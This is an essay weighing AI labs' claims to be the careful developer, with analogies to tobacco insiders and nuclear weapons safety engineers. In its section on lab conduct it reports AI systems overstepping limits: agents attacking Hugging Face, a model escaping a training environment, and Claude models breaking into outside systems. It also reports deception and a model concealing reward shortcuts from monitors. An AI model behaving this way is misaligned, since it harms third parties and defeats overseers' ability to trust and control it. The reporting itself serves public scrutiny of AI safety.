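The labs themselves also promise to reduce the harm. The argument "better us than them" helped launch at least three labs, each founded by people worried about a lab that already existed.

### The founders' reasons

In a May 2015 email published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk he was almost sure nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, and according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, Musk was obsessed with the idea that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and his corporate bosses would dominate the world's most powerful technology. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

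Besides having good intentions, Altman planned a rule that outsiders could check. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, he described a plan for a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. A researcher at Google could have asked for the same rule there.

Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, made a similar argument. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter kouteiheika quoted the company's description of its work as a "calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than with less careful developers. kouteiheika challenged this by asking what was safe about helping the US military kill people.

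Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said he would pause AI if he could, but didn't think it was realistic. In a Fox News interview that April, he accused OpenAI of training its models to lie. He wanted to build an AI that cared about understanding the universe. He thought such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of the universe.

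Musk also sued OpenAI, which he had put $38 million into in its early years. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. When the case came to trial in April 2026, Musk testified that AI could kill everyone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told his lawyer it was "ironic" that Musk was building a company in the same field despite these risks, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. Axios reports that she suspected a number of people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

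The judge had in effect carried out a rival swap, since Musk was asking jurors to distrust a for-profit AI company while he ran one himself. That was a good reason to doubt that xAI was the answer, but neither it nor the verdict showed that OpenAI had kept its promises. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors found after two hours that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, and that the judge accepted their finding. She had already ruled that AI catastrophe was outside the scope of the case.

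### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

Bengio complains that each American lab trusts only itself with powerful AI, and the labs' leaders can be scathing about one another. In a memo to staff that leaked in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater". Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, asks how much the two companies can be expected to cooperate on safety.

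If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Suppose an outsider gives each lab a 20% chance of being the most careful, then learns that one of them sincerely believes it is. That belief is evidence only if the most careful lab is more likely to hold it than the others are. If the most careful lab would hold it 95% of the time and any other lab 90% of the time, her estimate for that lab should rise from 20% to 21%. An action that the most careful lab would take 60% of the time, and any other lab only 20% of the time, is much stronger evidence. Seeing a lab take that action should raise her estimate from 20% to 43%.

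The argument "better us than them" may only require a lab to be more careful than whoever would lead without it, not the most careful of all. Several labs could truthfully claim this at once. But if being better than the worst lab is enough, the argument justifies every lab except one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) adds that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

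Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two people who are equally well informed and good at judging a question give different answers. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends working out their shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in the past each has been right about equally often. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident. The first friend can't dismiss the second by saying "my answer is $43, so you must have slipped", because her own arithmetic is what they disagree about. She needs a reason independent of it, such as knowing that he has been drinking.

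Elga (2007) similarly argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that when you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before working through the question, had you known that the two of you would disagree. If you could favour your own answer merely because it was yours, you could go through a long series of disagreements, count yourself right in most of them, and conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking an answer.

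On this view, Anthropic's leaders can't cite their low opinion of OpenAI's attitude to risk as evidence that they are better judges of which company is careful, since that opinion is part of the dispute. They could cite a history of accurate forecasts or the findings of outside auditors. Leaders of both companies also have an independent reason to distrust themselves, because people who own part of a company gain from believing in it. Brockman acknowledged in court that his stake in OpenAI may be worth more than $20 billion.

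Elga recognised that many real disputes are more complicated than one over a restaurant bill. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too. If they set all of those aside, they may have no opinion left about which of them is the better judge. Labs that disagree about military contracts, regulation and how dangerous AI is may be in this position. If so, Elga's rule doesn't require them to move towards each other's views.

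Thomas Kelly thinks Christensen and Elga give the original evidence too little weight. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he argues that if two people have the same evidence and only one has weighed it correctly, that person has better reason for her view and need not move halfway towards the other. He accepts that the disagreement is also evidence, so she may have to move a little.

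If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and its leaders have judged the evidence well, Kelly would let them go on believing that it is. But leaders who had misjudged the evidence would feel just as sure, so his view doesn't help them find out whether they have judged it well. It helps outsiders even less, because they can't observe how well a chief executive has reasoned. On both Kelly's view and Christensen's, outsiders have to look at what the labs have done.

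### What the labs have done

Until February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

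In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, an Anthropic insider defended the company's decision to withdraw its promise to stop. The policy had always allowed for revision, and had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The insider is right about the policy's text, but a promise to stop earns trust because people expect it to hold even when stopping would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because stopping would have done so.

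In an earlier dispute of the same kind, the forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then releasing models that did. Carlsmith grants that there is some evidence of this. He also thinks Anthropic took costly steps to hold back, which suggests that its reluctance was genuine. In his view, benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way isn't the same as breaking a promise. That distinction affects how much blame Anthropic deserves, but an outsider predicting what it will do next has reason for caution in either case.

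The new policy removed what may have been Anthropic's best answer to a rival swap. Any lab can say that it would stop if the others did. However, Anthropic still makes its changes easy for outsiders to see. By July it had issued four more versions of the policy, and it publishes marked-up copies showing the revisions.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon provides a cleaner comparison, because several labs faced similar terms. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Axios reports that rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms Anthropic had rejected. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. Anthropic's refusal was public and put government business at risk, so it is good evidence that the company will give up money for some of its principles.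 It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic can control a superintelligence. People who think elected governments should decide how to use weapons may not count the refusal in Anthropic's favour.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

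The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of only two to three days for the training delay, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research. It would then postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

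Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are close behind, so the delay is some evidence that its leaders will accept a commercial cost for safety. But if the group's estimate is right, the delay gives everyone else only about a twentieth of that time. An insider who wants to argue that Anthropic makes the world safer should rely on the smaller number.

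Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been about to use its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably blow the whistle. Showing an outside evaluator the training schedule from before the decision would settle the matter better than either guess.

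Someone who admires Anthropic's delay should also consider what OpenAI did two months earlier. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit, since it announced the cancellation just before its developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI still planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it hadn't thrown the training away.

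OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. The first came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the second to a model that got out of a restricted training environment. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with the model it was about to train. This difference favors Anthropic, but only modestly, because it had accidents of its own that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests.

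Pauses are also an unreliable measure of responsibility, because a lab that has secured its models well may have less reason to stop than one that keeps losing control of them. Cancelling a finished model because it failed a safety test is better evidence, since every lab runs such tests and would rather sell the model.

METR, the independent evaluator that Benton joined, reviewed both companies in 2026. Anthropic gave it access to internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had understated the acceleration. Anthropic deserves credit for letting in a reviewer who was free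 to say so. But the error in its report made the company look safer, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could help other developers speed up, which may be true, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

Access for reviewers separates Anthropic from OpenAI less clearly than one might expect. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack too, and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part. A clearer comparison would look at how much each company lets a reviewer see when nothing has gone wrong, and whether it changes its plans after the review.

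**Google DeepMind.** Hassabis, like Amodei, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. This is easy to say, so it is weaker evidence of responsibility than an embarrassing disclosure. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model then mentioned fewer of them, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11% to 36%. Other labs could use this finding to avoid the same mistake, and a company that cared only about its image would not have published it. The disclosure is evidence that Google was honest about one error, but it doesn't show that Google would hold back a profitable model.

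A claim that Anthropic is more responsible than its rivals should specify what it is more responsible about. On this evidence, Anthropic can reasonably claim to have given up more than its rivals over the military use of AI. Its claim to be the lab most willing to stop is weaker than it was before February, and OpenAI can now make a similar one.

### What if every lab reasoned this way?

A stricter test than the rival swap is to consider what would happen if every lab acted on the same argument. Each founder who joined the race because they thought it needed someone more careful added another competitor, making it more likely that the technology would be built even if the next founder stayed out.

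Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that Anthropic is running a "race to the top", the effect on rivals that Karnofsky described. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that even its "top" is woefully inadequate. If Amodei's method works, it should make the labs more alike over time, so Anthropic would have to keep finding new ways to be better.

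A commenter under StanislavKrym's post used some illustrative numbers to explain why Anthropic won't stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if someone else does. Add one rival that is equally likely to win the race, and suppose that slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%. Anthropic's leaders would then expect these chances of a good outcome:

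| | The rival races | The rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic races** | 70% | 80% |
| **Anthropic slows down** | 60% | 90% |

Suppose Anthropic thinks the chance of a good outcome is 70% if it wins the race and 60% if its rival wins. If the rival races, Anthropic should then race too. If the rival's leaders think the same about themselves, both companies race, although both would prefer to slow down together. They can't both be right about who is safer. If the true figure is 60% whoever wins, both have accepted a 60% chance while believing they were getting 70%.

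With these numbers, each lab would slow down if it trusted the other to do so. But if the leaders thought slowing down together would give only a 75% chance, each lab would rather race on while its rival slowed, and they would be in a true prisoner's dilemma. The labs' incentives therefore depend largely on whether their leaders think a shared slowdown is safer than winning.

Carlsmith considers a more demanding form of this objection, from decision theory. Two people who reason the same way will probably make the same choice, so some theories tell each of them to follow the policy they would want both to follow. On that view, Anthropic should drop out of the race because it would want every lab to. Carlsmith again replies that some companies would race regardless, including some that might yet enter. Their choices don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't expect them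 to stop because it stops. He notes that some theories might tell Anthropic to follow the policy those companies would adopt if they had better values, but he finds this less natural.

Some evidence supports his reply. According to Condon, President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Jackson thinks the companies trailing OpenAI and Anthropic have huge incentives to disregard safety concerns.

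The reply gives Anthropic a reason not to shut down alone, but it doesn't excuse racing against labs that do reason as Anthropic does. If Altman and Amodei both want to slow down but each keeps racing for fear of the other, the objection applies to both, even if a third company would never listen. They could slow down together by as much as their lead over that company allows. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate with China. He would resume research, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

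Carlsmith doesn't treat his reply as permanent. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

A lab that uses his reply also has to consider how its rivals see it. Amodei calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and a competitor who quoted only those words could portray Anthropic as a lab that will keep racing regardless. Amodei could fairly answer that he has asked for a slower pace and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He would be more convincing if Anthropic published the exact terms on which it would slow down, including which rivals would have to join and who would check. Any lab that refused the same terms would then have to explain why.

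## What insiders achieved in the tobacco industry and in nuclear weapons laboratories

Amodei tried an industry swap himself in a November 2025 interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, saying that AI companies that kept quiet about the dangers of their products could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew about the dangers of theirs but did not talk about or prevent them. He answered people who call Anthropic's own approach "safety theater" by saying that some of it "just can be verified now" and some of it will depend on the future, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

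Amodei was comparing companies, but a tester who applies the insider argument to a tobacco chemist or a weapons engineer also needs to know what such people achieved. Many who make the comparison have only a general impression that insiders achieved nothing. Lawsuits, declassified files and former employees have provided a good deal of evidence, and some of it favours the insiders.

### The cigarette that Liggett never sold

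James Mold, assistant director of research at the small American cigarette company Liggett, was a real counterpart to the chemist who removes toxins from smoke. Experiments at Liggett had confirmed that substances in cigarette smoke gave mice cancer, and the company's scientists looked for a way to destroy those substances. They added palladium nitrate to the tobacco as a catalyst, which made it burn more completely and left fewer harmful by-products in the smoke. SourceWatch's *Project XA* puts the cost at $15 million over twelve years, though other accounts trace the work back more than twenty years.

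Mold later testified that the cigarette had done well enough in consumer tests to go on sale, and that it "eliminated carcinogenic activity". His team could decide how to make it but not whether to sell it. According to the testimony in SourceWatch, after 1975 lawyers attended every meeting about the project, collected everyone's notes, and used any problem that came up to try to end it. Liggett abandoned the project in about 1979. SourceWatch's *James D. Mold* quotes Mold's explanation that managers feared a safer cigarette would incriminate the company for what it had sold before.

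Liggett had strong commercial reasons to go ahead with XA. The company was struggling and had once hoped XA would save it, according to a 1998 news report, *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette* (Media Awareness Project). But a cigarette that saved Liggett could have ruined its competitors, who were telling juries that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. Lawrence Meyer, a former Liggett lawyer, testified about conspiracy and threats that year (*Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, Seattle Times). *Pure Smoke* (Givelber, 2005) quotes a summary by a rival company's lawyers, who wrote that Liggett cancelled its plans because of its competitors as well as the fear of lawsuits, then used its patent to stop anyone else from using the invention.

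If these accounts are right, Mold had only the technical half of premise 2. His cigarette might have saved lives, but the people who controlled the product chose to keep it in the laboratory, so his job didn't save any.

Nobody knows how much safer XA would have been, because the tests used mice and no one smoked it for thirty years. The claim that companies held back safer cigarettes also failed in the court that examined it most thoroughly. The US government sued the main cigarette makers in 1999, and in 2004 Judge Gladys Kessler let this claim go to trial along with the others (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, 2004). In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for more than fifty years, suppressing research and destroying documents. But she found that the government had not proved that they deliberately chose not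 to market less hazardous cigarettes (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*), and she did not hold Liggett liable. An appeal court upheld part of her decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*).

Her findings about research are more relevant to AI safety staff, many of whom look for dangers rather than design products. In 1980, Philip Morris recruited the psychologist Victor DeNoble to set up a laboratory to search for a nicotine substitute. His experiments on rats showed how addictive nicotine was. The company closed the laboratory and fired him in 1984 because of these findings, according to SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, though Philip Morris gave other reasons. He could not tell the public what he had found until 1994, when Congress secured his release from a confidentiality agreement.

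R.J. Reynolds closed its own animal laboratory, which staff called the "mouse house", in 1970. Givelber quotes one of its scientists as thinking that the company did not want to collect evidence against itself. Company officials said that an outside body could do the work more efficiently. A toxicologist whom the company's lawyers hired in 1985 blamed the closure on poor management and overspending. An outsider would face the same mix of explanations today when trying to judge why a lab had shut down a safety team.

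### Jeffrey Wigand's two careers

In 1989 Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool and Lucky Strike, hired the biochemist Jeffrey Wigand to work on a safer cigarette, and he became its vice president of research. That October one of the company's lawyers, J. Kendrick Wells III, rejected a proposal to approach regulators about selling modified cigarettes. According to Givelber, Wells wrote that science had not established that smoking caused disease and that no cigarette could be safer than another, even though the company had hired Wigand to develop a safer one.

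Despite his senior title, Wigand seems not to have reduced the harm from Brown & Williamson's cigarettes in his four years at the company. His diary, as the Los Angeles Times (1996) describes it, shows an energetic but naive executive who clashed with Wells and with the company's president, Thomas Sandefur. Brown & Williamson dropped the safer cigarette and fired him in March 1993. According to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*, the company sued him several months later for telling a colleague about his severance terms and tried to take away his medical benefits, and he settled by signing a lifelong confidentiality agreement.

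He did far more after he left. He met secretly with David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and no relation to the judge, and explained how the company manipulated nicotine. In November 1995 he testified in a lawsuit that Sandefur had lied when he told Congress he believed nicotine was not addictive, and that lawyers had concealed damaging research. The company denied it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* reports. CBS had already recorded an interview with him but held it back for fear of a lawsuit. It broadcast the interview only after the *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony, as the 60 Minutes transcript explains.

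At that point cigarette makers had never paid "even a nickel in damages", according to Time. In June 1997 they reached a provisional settlement with the states, and PBS calls Wigand's testimony the most important evidence to come from within the industry. Congress did not pass the law the settlement required, but in November 1998 the companies promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their advertising. They raised prices to pay for it, and higher prices make people smoke less, so Wigand probably helped to save lives, although nobody can say how many. He also had help from Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had not taken his job to make cigarettes safer. Williams had worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, and in 1994 he leaked thousands of pages of the company's documents.

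Wigand's example doesn't show that new recruits to AI labs can do much as whistleblowers, which Rogero doubts. Wigand was a vice president, and Rogero argues that companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff. Wigand's evidence was also valuable because the company had hidden so much. A whistleblower at a lab that published its bad news would have less to reveal. Somebody who takes a job to reveal secrets later also needs to be willing to lose it, whereas the usual insider argument is a reason to keep it.

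### Low-tar cigarettes

Cigarette companies adopted some of their chemists' ideas for reducing the poisons in smoke. They added filters and ventilation holes and sold the cigarettes as "light" or "low-tar". A machine that took puffs of a standard size at standard intervals measured less tar in the smoke from these cigarettes.

Smokers do not puff like machines. A person addicted to nicotine tends to keep taking in about the same amount of it, by inhaling a weaker cigarette more deeply, puffing more often or covering the ventilation holes. The amount of tar she takes in then depends on how much tar comes with each milligram of nicotine:

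> tar taken in = nicotine taken in × (tar ÷ nicotine)

Suppose a smoking machine measures 12 milligrams of tar and 1 of nicotine from a regular cigarette, and 6 of tar and 0.5 of nicotine from a light one. Both deliver 12 times as much tar as nicotine, so someone who takes in 20 milligrams of nicotine a day will take in 240 milligrams of tar from either, although the light cigarette looks half as dangerous in the test.

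In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence in its Monograph 13 and found no benefit to public health from fifty years of changes in cigarette design. HHS, the US health department, reports that light cigarettes had not proved safer and were just as addictive. They may have done harm overall, because some worried smokers who might otherwise have quit switched to them. Judge Kessler found that the companies had distorted the truth about light cigarettes to discourage people from quitting, and she banned the word "light" from their marketing.

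The companies' dishonesty only partly explains the mistake. In 1966 the US Public Health Service itself said that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine were probably less harmful. A chemist who worked on them in 1970 could have told his friends, sincerely and with official support, that he was saving lives. He could also have said that his managers adopted his proposals, which is probably the best distinction an insider can offer. That would have been true, but it would not have supported his claim, because the changes did not work.

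AI labs also rely on tests that may not measure what matters. For example, after Google accidentally applied a penalty during training, its model left more of the shortcuts it took unmentioned. Counting only the shortcuts it mentioned would have made the model appear to be improving.

### Nicotine without smoke

By the 1980s R.J. Reynolds had concluded that a cigarette could not be much safer if it burned tobacco. In documents that Givelber quotes, the company acknowledged that combustion causes "biological activity", the industry's euphemism for cancer. Its scientists designed Premier, which heated the tobacco instead, and its managers put it on sale in 1988. According to EBSCO's *R. J. Reynolds Abandons “Smokeless” Cigarette Project*, the company spent nearly half a billion dollars on research and development, then found that Premier smelled very unpleasant when people lit it with a match.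 The company abandoned Premier in early 1989.

Public health groups had opposed Premier too, and the American Medical Association led an attempt to have the FDA regulate it as a drug. They had reason to be suspicious after low-tar cigarettes, but Premier's designers were right that avoiding combustion reduces harm. In January 2025 the FDA authorised the sale of 20 Zyn nicotine pouch products, finding that they contain much smaller amounts of harmful substances than cigarettes and carry a lower risk of cancer. The same month the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, reported strong evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people stop smoking than patches or gum do. These products are still addictive, and researchers know little about the effects of using them for decades. But most specialists now think a smoker who switches to them completely will be much better off.

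Whether such products reduce total harm depends on who uses them. Suppose, for illustration, that one does a tenth as much damage as smoking. A smoker who switches avoids nine-tenths of the damage, and a person who would never have smoked but takes up the new product suffers a tenth. The product would reduce total harm if it attracted fewer than nine such people for every smoker who switched. It would also harm smokers who would otherwise have quit nicotine.

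This is more favorable to the insider argument than Mold's experience. A company that sells cigarettes can also develop something much less deadly, and Philip Morris International, which sells both Zyn and a heated tobacco product called IQOS, has profited from doing so. After heated tobacco went on sale in Japan, cigarette sales there began to fall several times faster than before. But the company still sells hundreds of billions of cigarettes a year, and much of the pressure to change came from outside. Hon Lik, a Chinese pharmacist, invented the modern e-cigarette in 2003, and the tobacco companies later introduced their own.

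Derek Yach, who had helped create the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control, tried to speed up this change with money from the industry but without joining a tobacco company. In 2017 he launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World after Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for twelve years. He could decide which research to fund but had no say over what Philip Morris sold. The WHO refused to work with the foundation, and the deans of 17 North American schools of public health said they would not take its money. Yach left in 2021. The foundation ended its agreement with the company in 2023 and has since changed its name.

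Yach may have been right that smokers needed safer sources of nicotine. But his grants had no clear effect on how many people smoke, and his experience suggests that a company's past can limit what even a well-qualified ally achieves with its help. An AI lab that had broken promises could face the same problem if it later made a true and important claim about safety.

### Bob Peurifoy and the bombs that might have gone off

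On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs, each with a yield of four megatons. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A single switch in the "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion, according to Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive (2022). Bombers carrying nuclear weapons also crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

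Sandia National Laboratories, in New Mexico, designs the parts of American nuclear weapons that surround the nuclear core. After the crash in Greenland, defence officials required that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident be no more than one in a million. Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon components to see how they failed. They learned that a charred circuit board could begin to conduct electricity, and that melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit. By 1972 they had worked out three principles for a safer design:

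1. The signal that arms the weapon should be one that no fire, crash or lightning strike could produce by chance.
2. A strong barrier should keep any other electricity away from the detonators.
3. Some part that the weapon needs in order to explode should fail in a fire before the barrier does.

They also recommended a conventional explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. In the crashes in Spain and Greenland, the ordinary explosives around the nuclear cores had detonated and scattered plutonium.

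Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He read the accident reports, concluded that the country was living on borrowed time, and required every new design to follow the three principles. He did not have the power to fix the thousands of weapons the military already had. In 1974 he and Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, put their concerns on record in a letter that listed seven types of air-delivered weapon to be modified or retired. William Stevens, who ran Sandia's safety department, wrote in his history of the work that officials mostly responded by delaying. When the engineers displayed the burned parts on a board, some defence officials took it as an attack on how they had managed the stockpile.

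The first bombs with the new electrical system entered service in 1976, and the first with both that system and the safer explosive followed in 1979. Peurifoy and Stevens refused to approve new weapons without the system. Meanwhile, the engineers took their burned parts from office to office and showed them to more than 5,000 people. Bombers still stood ready for take-off with the old missiles on board. In September 1980, one of these bombers caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from its missiles.

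People outside Sandia finally brought about a change. In 1988 a review panel that Peurifoy had helped to recruit criticised the W69, the warhead on those missiles. In 1989 Senator John Glenn visited the laboratory, and a half-hour briefing from Peurifoy persuaded him to take the matter to the secretary of energy. In 1990 Peurifoy helped *Washington Post* reporters to expose the problem, and by the end of the year the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, had permanently banned bombers on peacetime alert from carrying the missile. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) counts twelve years of effort, but sixteen years had passed since Fowler's letter.

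Peurifoy is the strongest example here for the insider argument. He knew things that outsiders could not legally know, used his authority over new designs, and kept pressing for changes he could not order. Stan Spray of Sandia and Gordon Moe, who chaired the review panel, both worked with him and later said that nothing would have changed without him. That is good evidence for premise 3, though it comes from his allies. If he had left in protest in 1974, secrecy laws would have stopped him from explaining most of his reasons.

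It is harder to say how much harm he prevented. Weaver notes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, but this does not show that the old ones were safe. American weapons were involved in at least 31 serious accidents between 1950 and 1968. If each accident had carried an independent 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of no explosion in all 31. The record therefore cannot rule out a danger 90,000 times greater than the official limit, though the actual danger may have been far smaller.

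Peurifoy also deserves less credit for his most famous victory because of its timing. President George H. W. Bush ended the bombers' alert altogether in September 1991, little more than a year after Cheney first took the old missiles off alert. Without Peurifoy's campaign, the missiles would probably have stayed on alert for one more year. His rule for new designs, the part of the work he could decide for himself, was much less dramatic but probably did more good, because it applied to thousands of weapons for decades.

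Critics of the weapons laboratories question how far safety can justify their later work. Mello (1995) argued in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the remaining American weapons were already protected against accidental nuclear explosions, and that trying to make them completely safe guaranteed large budgets without clear results. Peurifoy came to share some of this suspicion, and complained after he retired that the managers of the weapons programme seemed to think their mission was to increase its budget and protect its payroll. Managers who had resisted one safety repair for sixteen years could welcome another safety project because it brought in money.

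None of this made the weapons less deadly if a president ordered their use. Safer bombs may even have made it easier for the country to keep so many of them. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence is indefensible could admire what Peurifoy did and still doubt that he should have spent his career designing bombs.

### Leaving Los Alamos and staying at Livermore

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had worked in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He thought that Nazi Germany might build an atomic bomb and that only another bomb could deter it. This belief was a form of premise 1, and he kept checking whether it held. At a dinner in March, he heard General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He asked to leave and was gone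 by Christmas.

In an essay forty years later, he explained why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to end the war with Japan and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others feared for their careers. Most, he wrote, were content to leave the moral question to somebody else. He did not remember his colleagues rushing to reconsider when the original reason for the project disappeared.

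Rotblat's departure did nothing to delay the bomb. Many others could do the physics, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not persuade anyone to follow him. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found. They brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957 and contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Some of his authority came from having worked at Los Alamos, as some of Wigand's came from his years at Brown & Williamson, but Rotblat had been at Los Alamos for less than a year.

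Rotblat and Peurifoy faced different questions, because Rotblat was helping to build the first bomb and Peurifoy was trying to stop existing bombs from exploding by accident. An AI researcher can ask which job hers resembles. If she makes models more capable because she fears that a rival will do so first, her job is closer to Rotblat's, and his example suggests deciding in advance what news about the rival would make her leave.

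Most weapons scientists defended their work differently from AI safety researchers. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former anti-nuclear campaigner, began studying the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California in the late 1980s and published *Nuclear Rites* in 1996. Most of the scientists he met believed that nuclear weapons prevented wars by making them too terrible to fight, and that designing better weapons therefore protected people. Some thought conventional weapons work would be harder to justify, because armies use those weapons. Few seemed to have agonised over taking the job, though Gusterson had expected to find them troubled by what they did.

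A Livermore designer, then, denied that the enterprise was harmful, rather than claiming to make it less harmful. An industry swap that has him say "I will make it safer from within" tests an argument he seldom used. He is a better match for someone at an AI lab who thinks that building superintelligence first will keep the peace.

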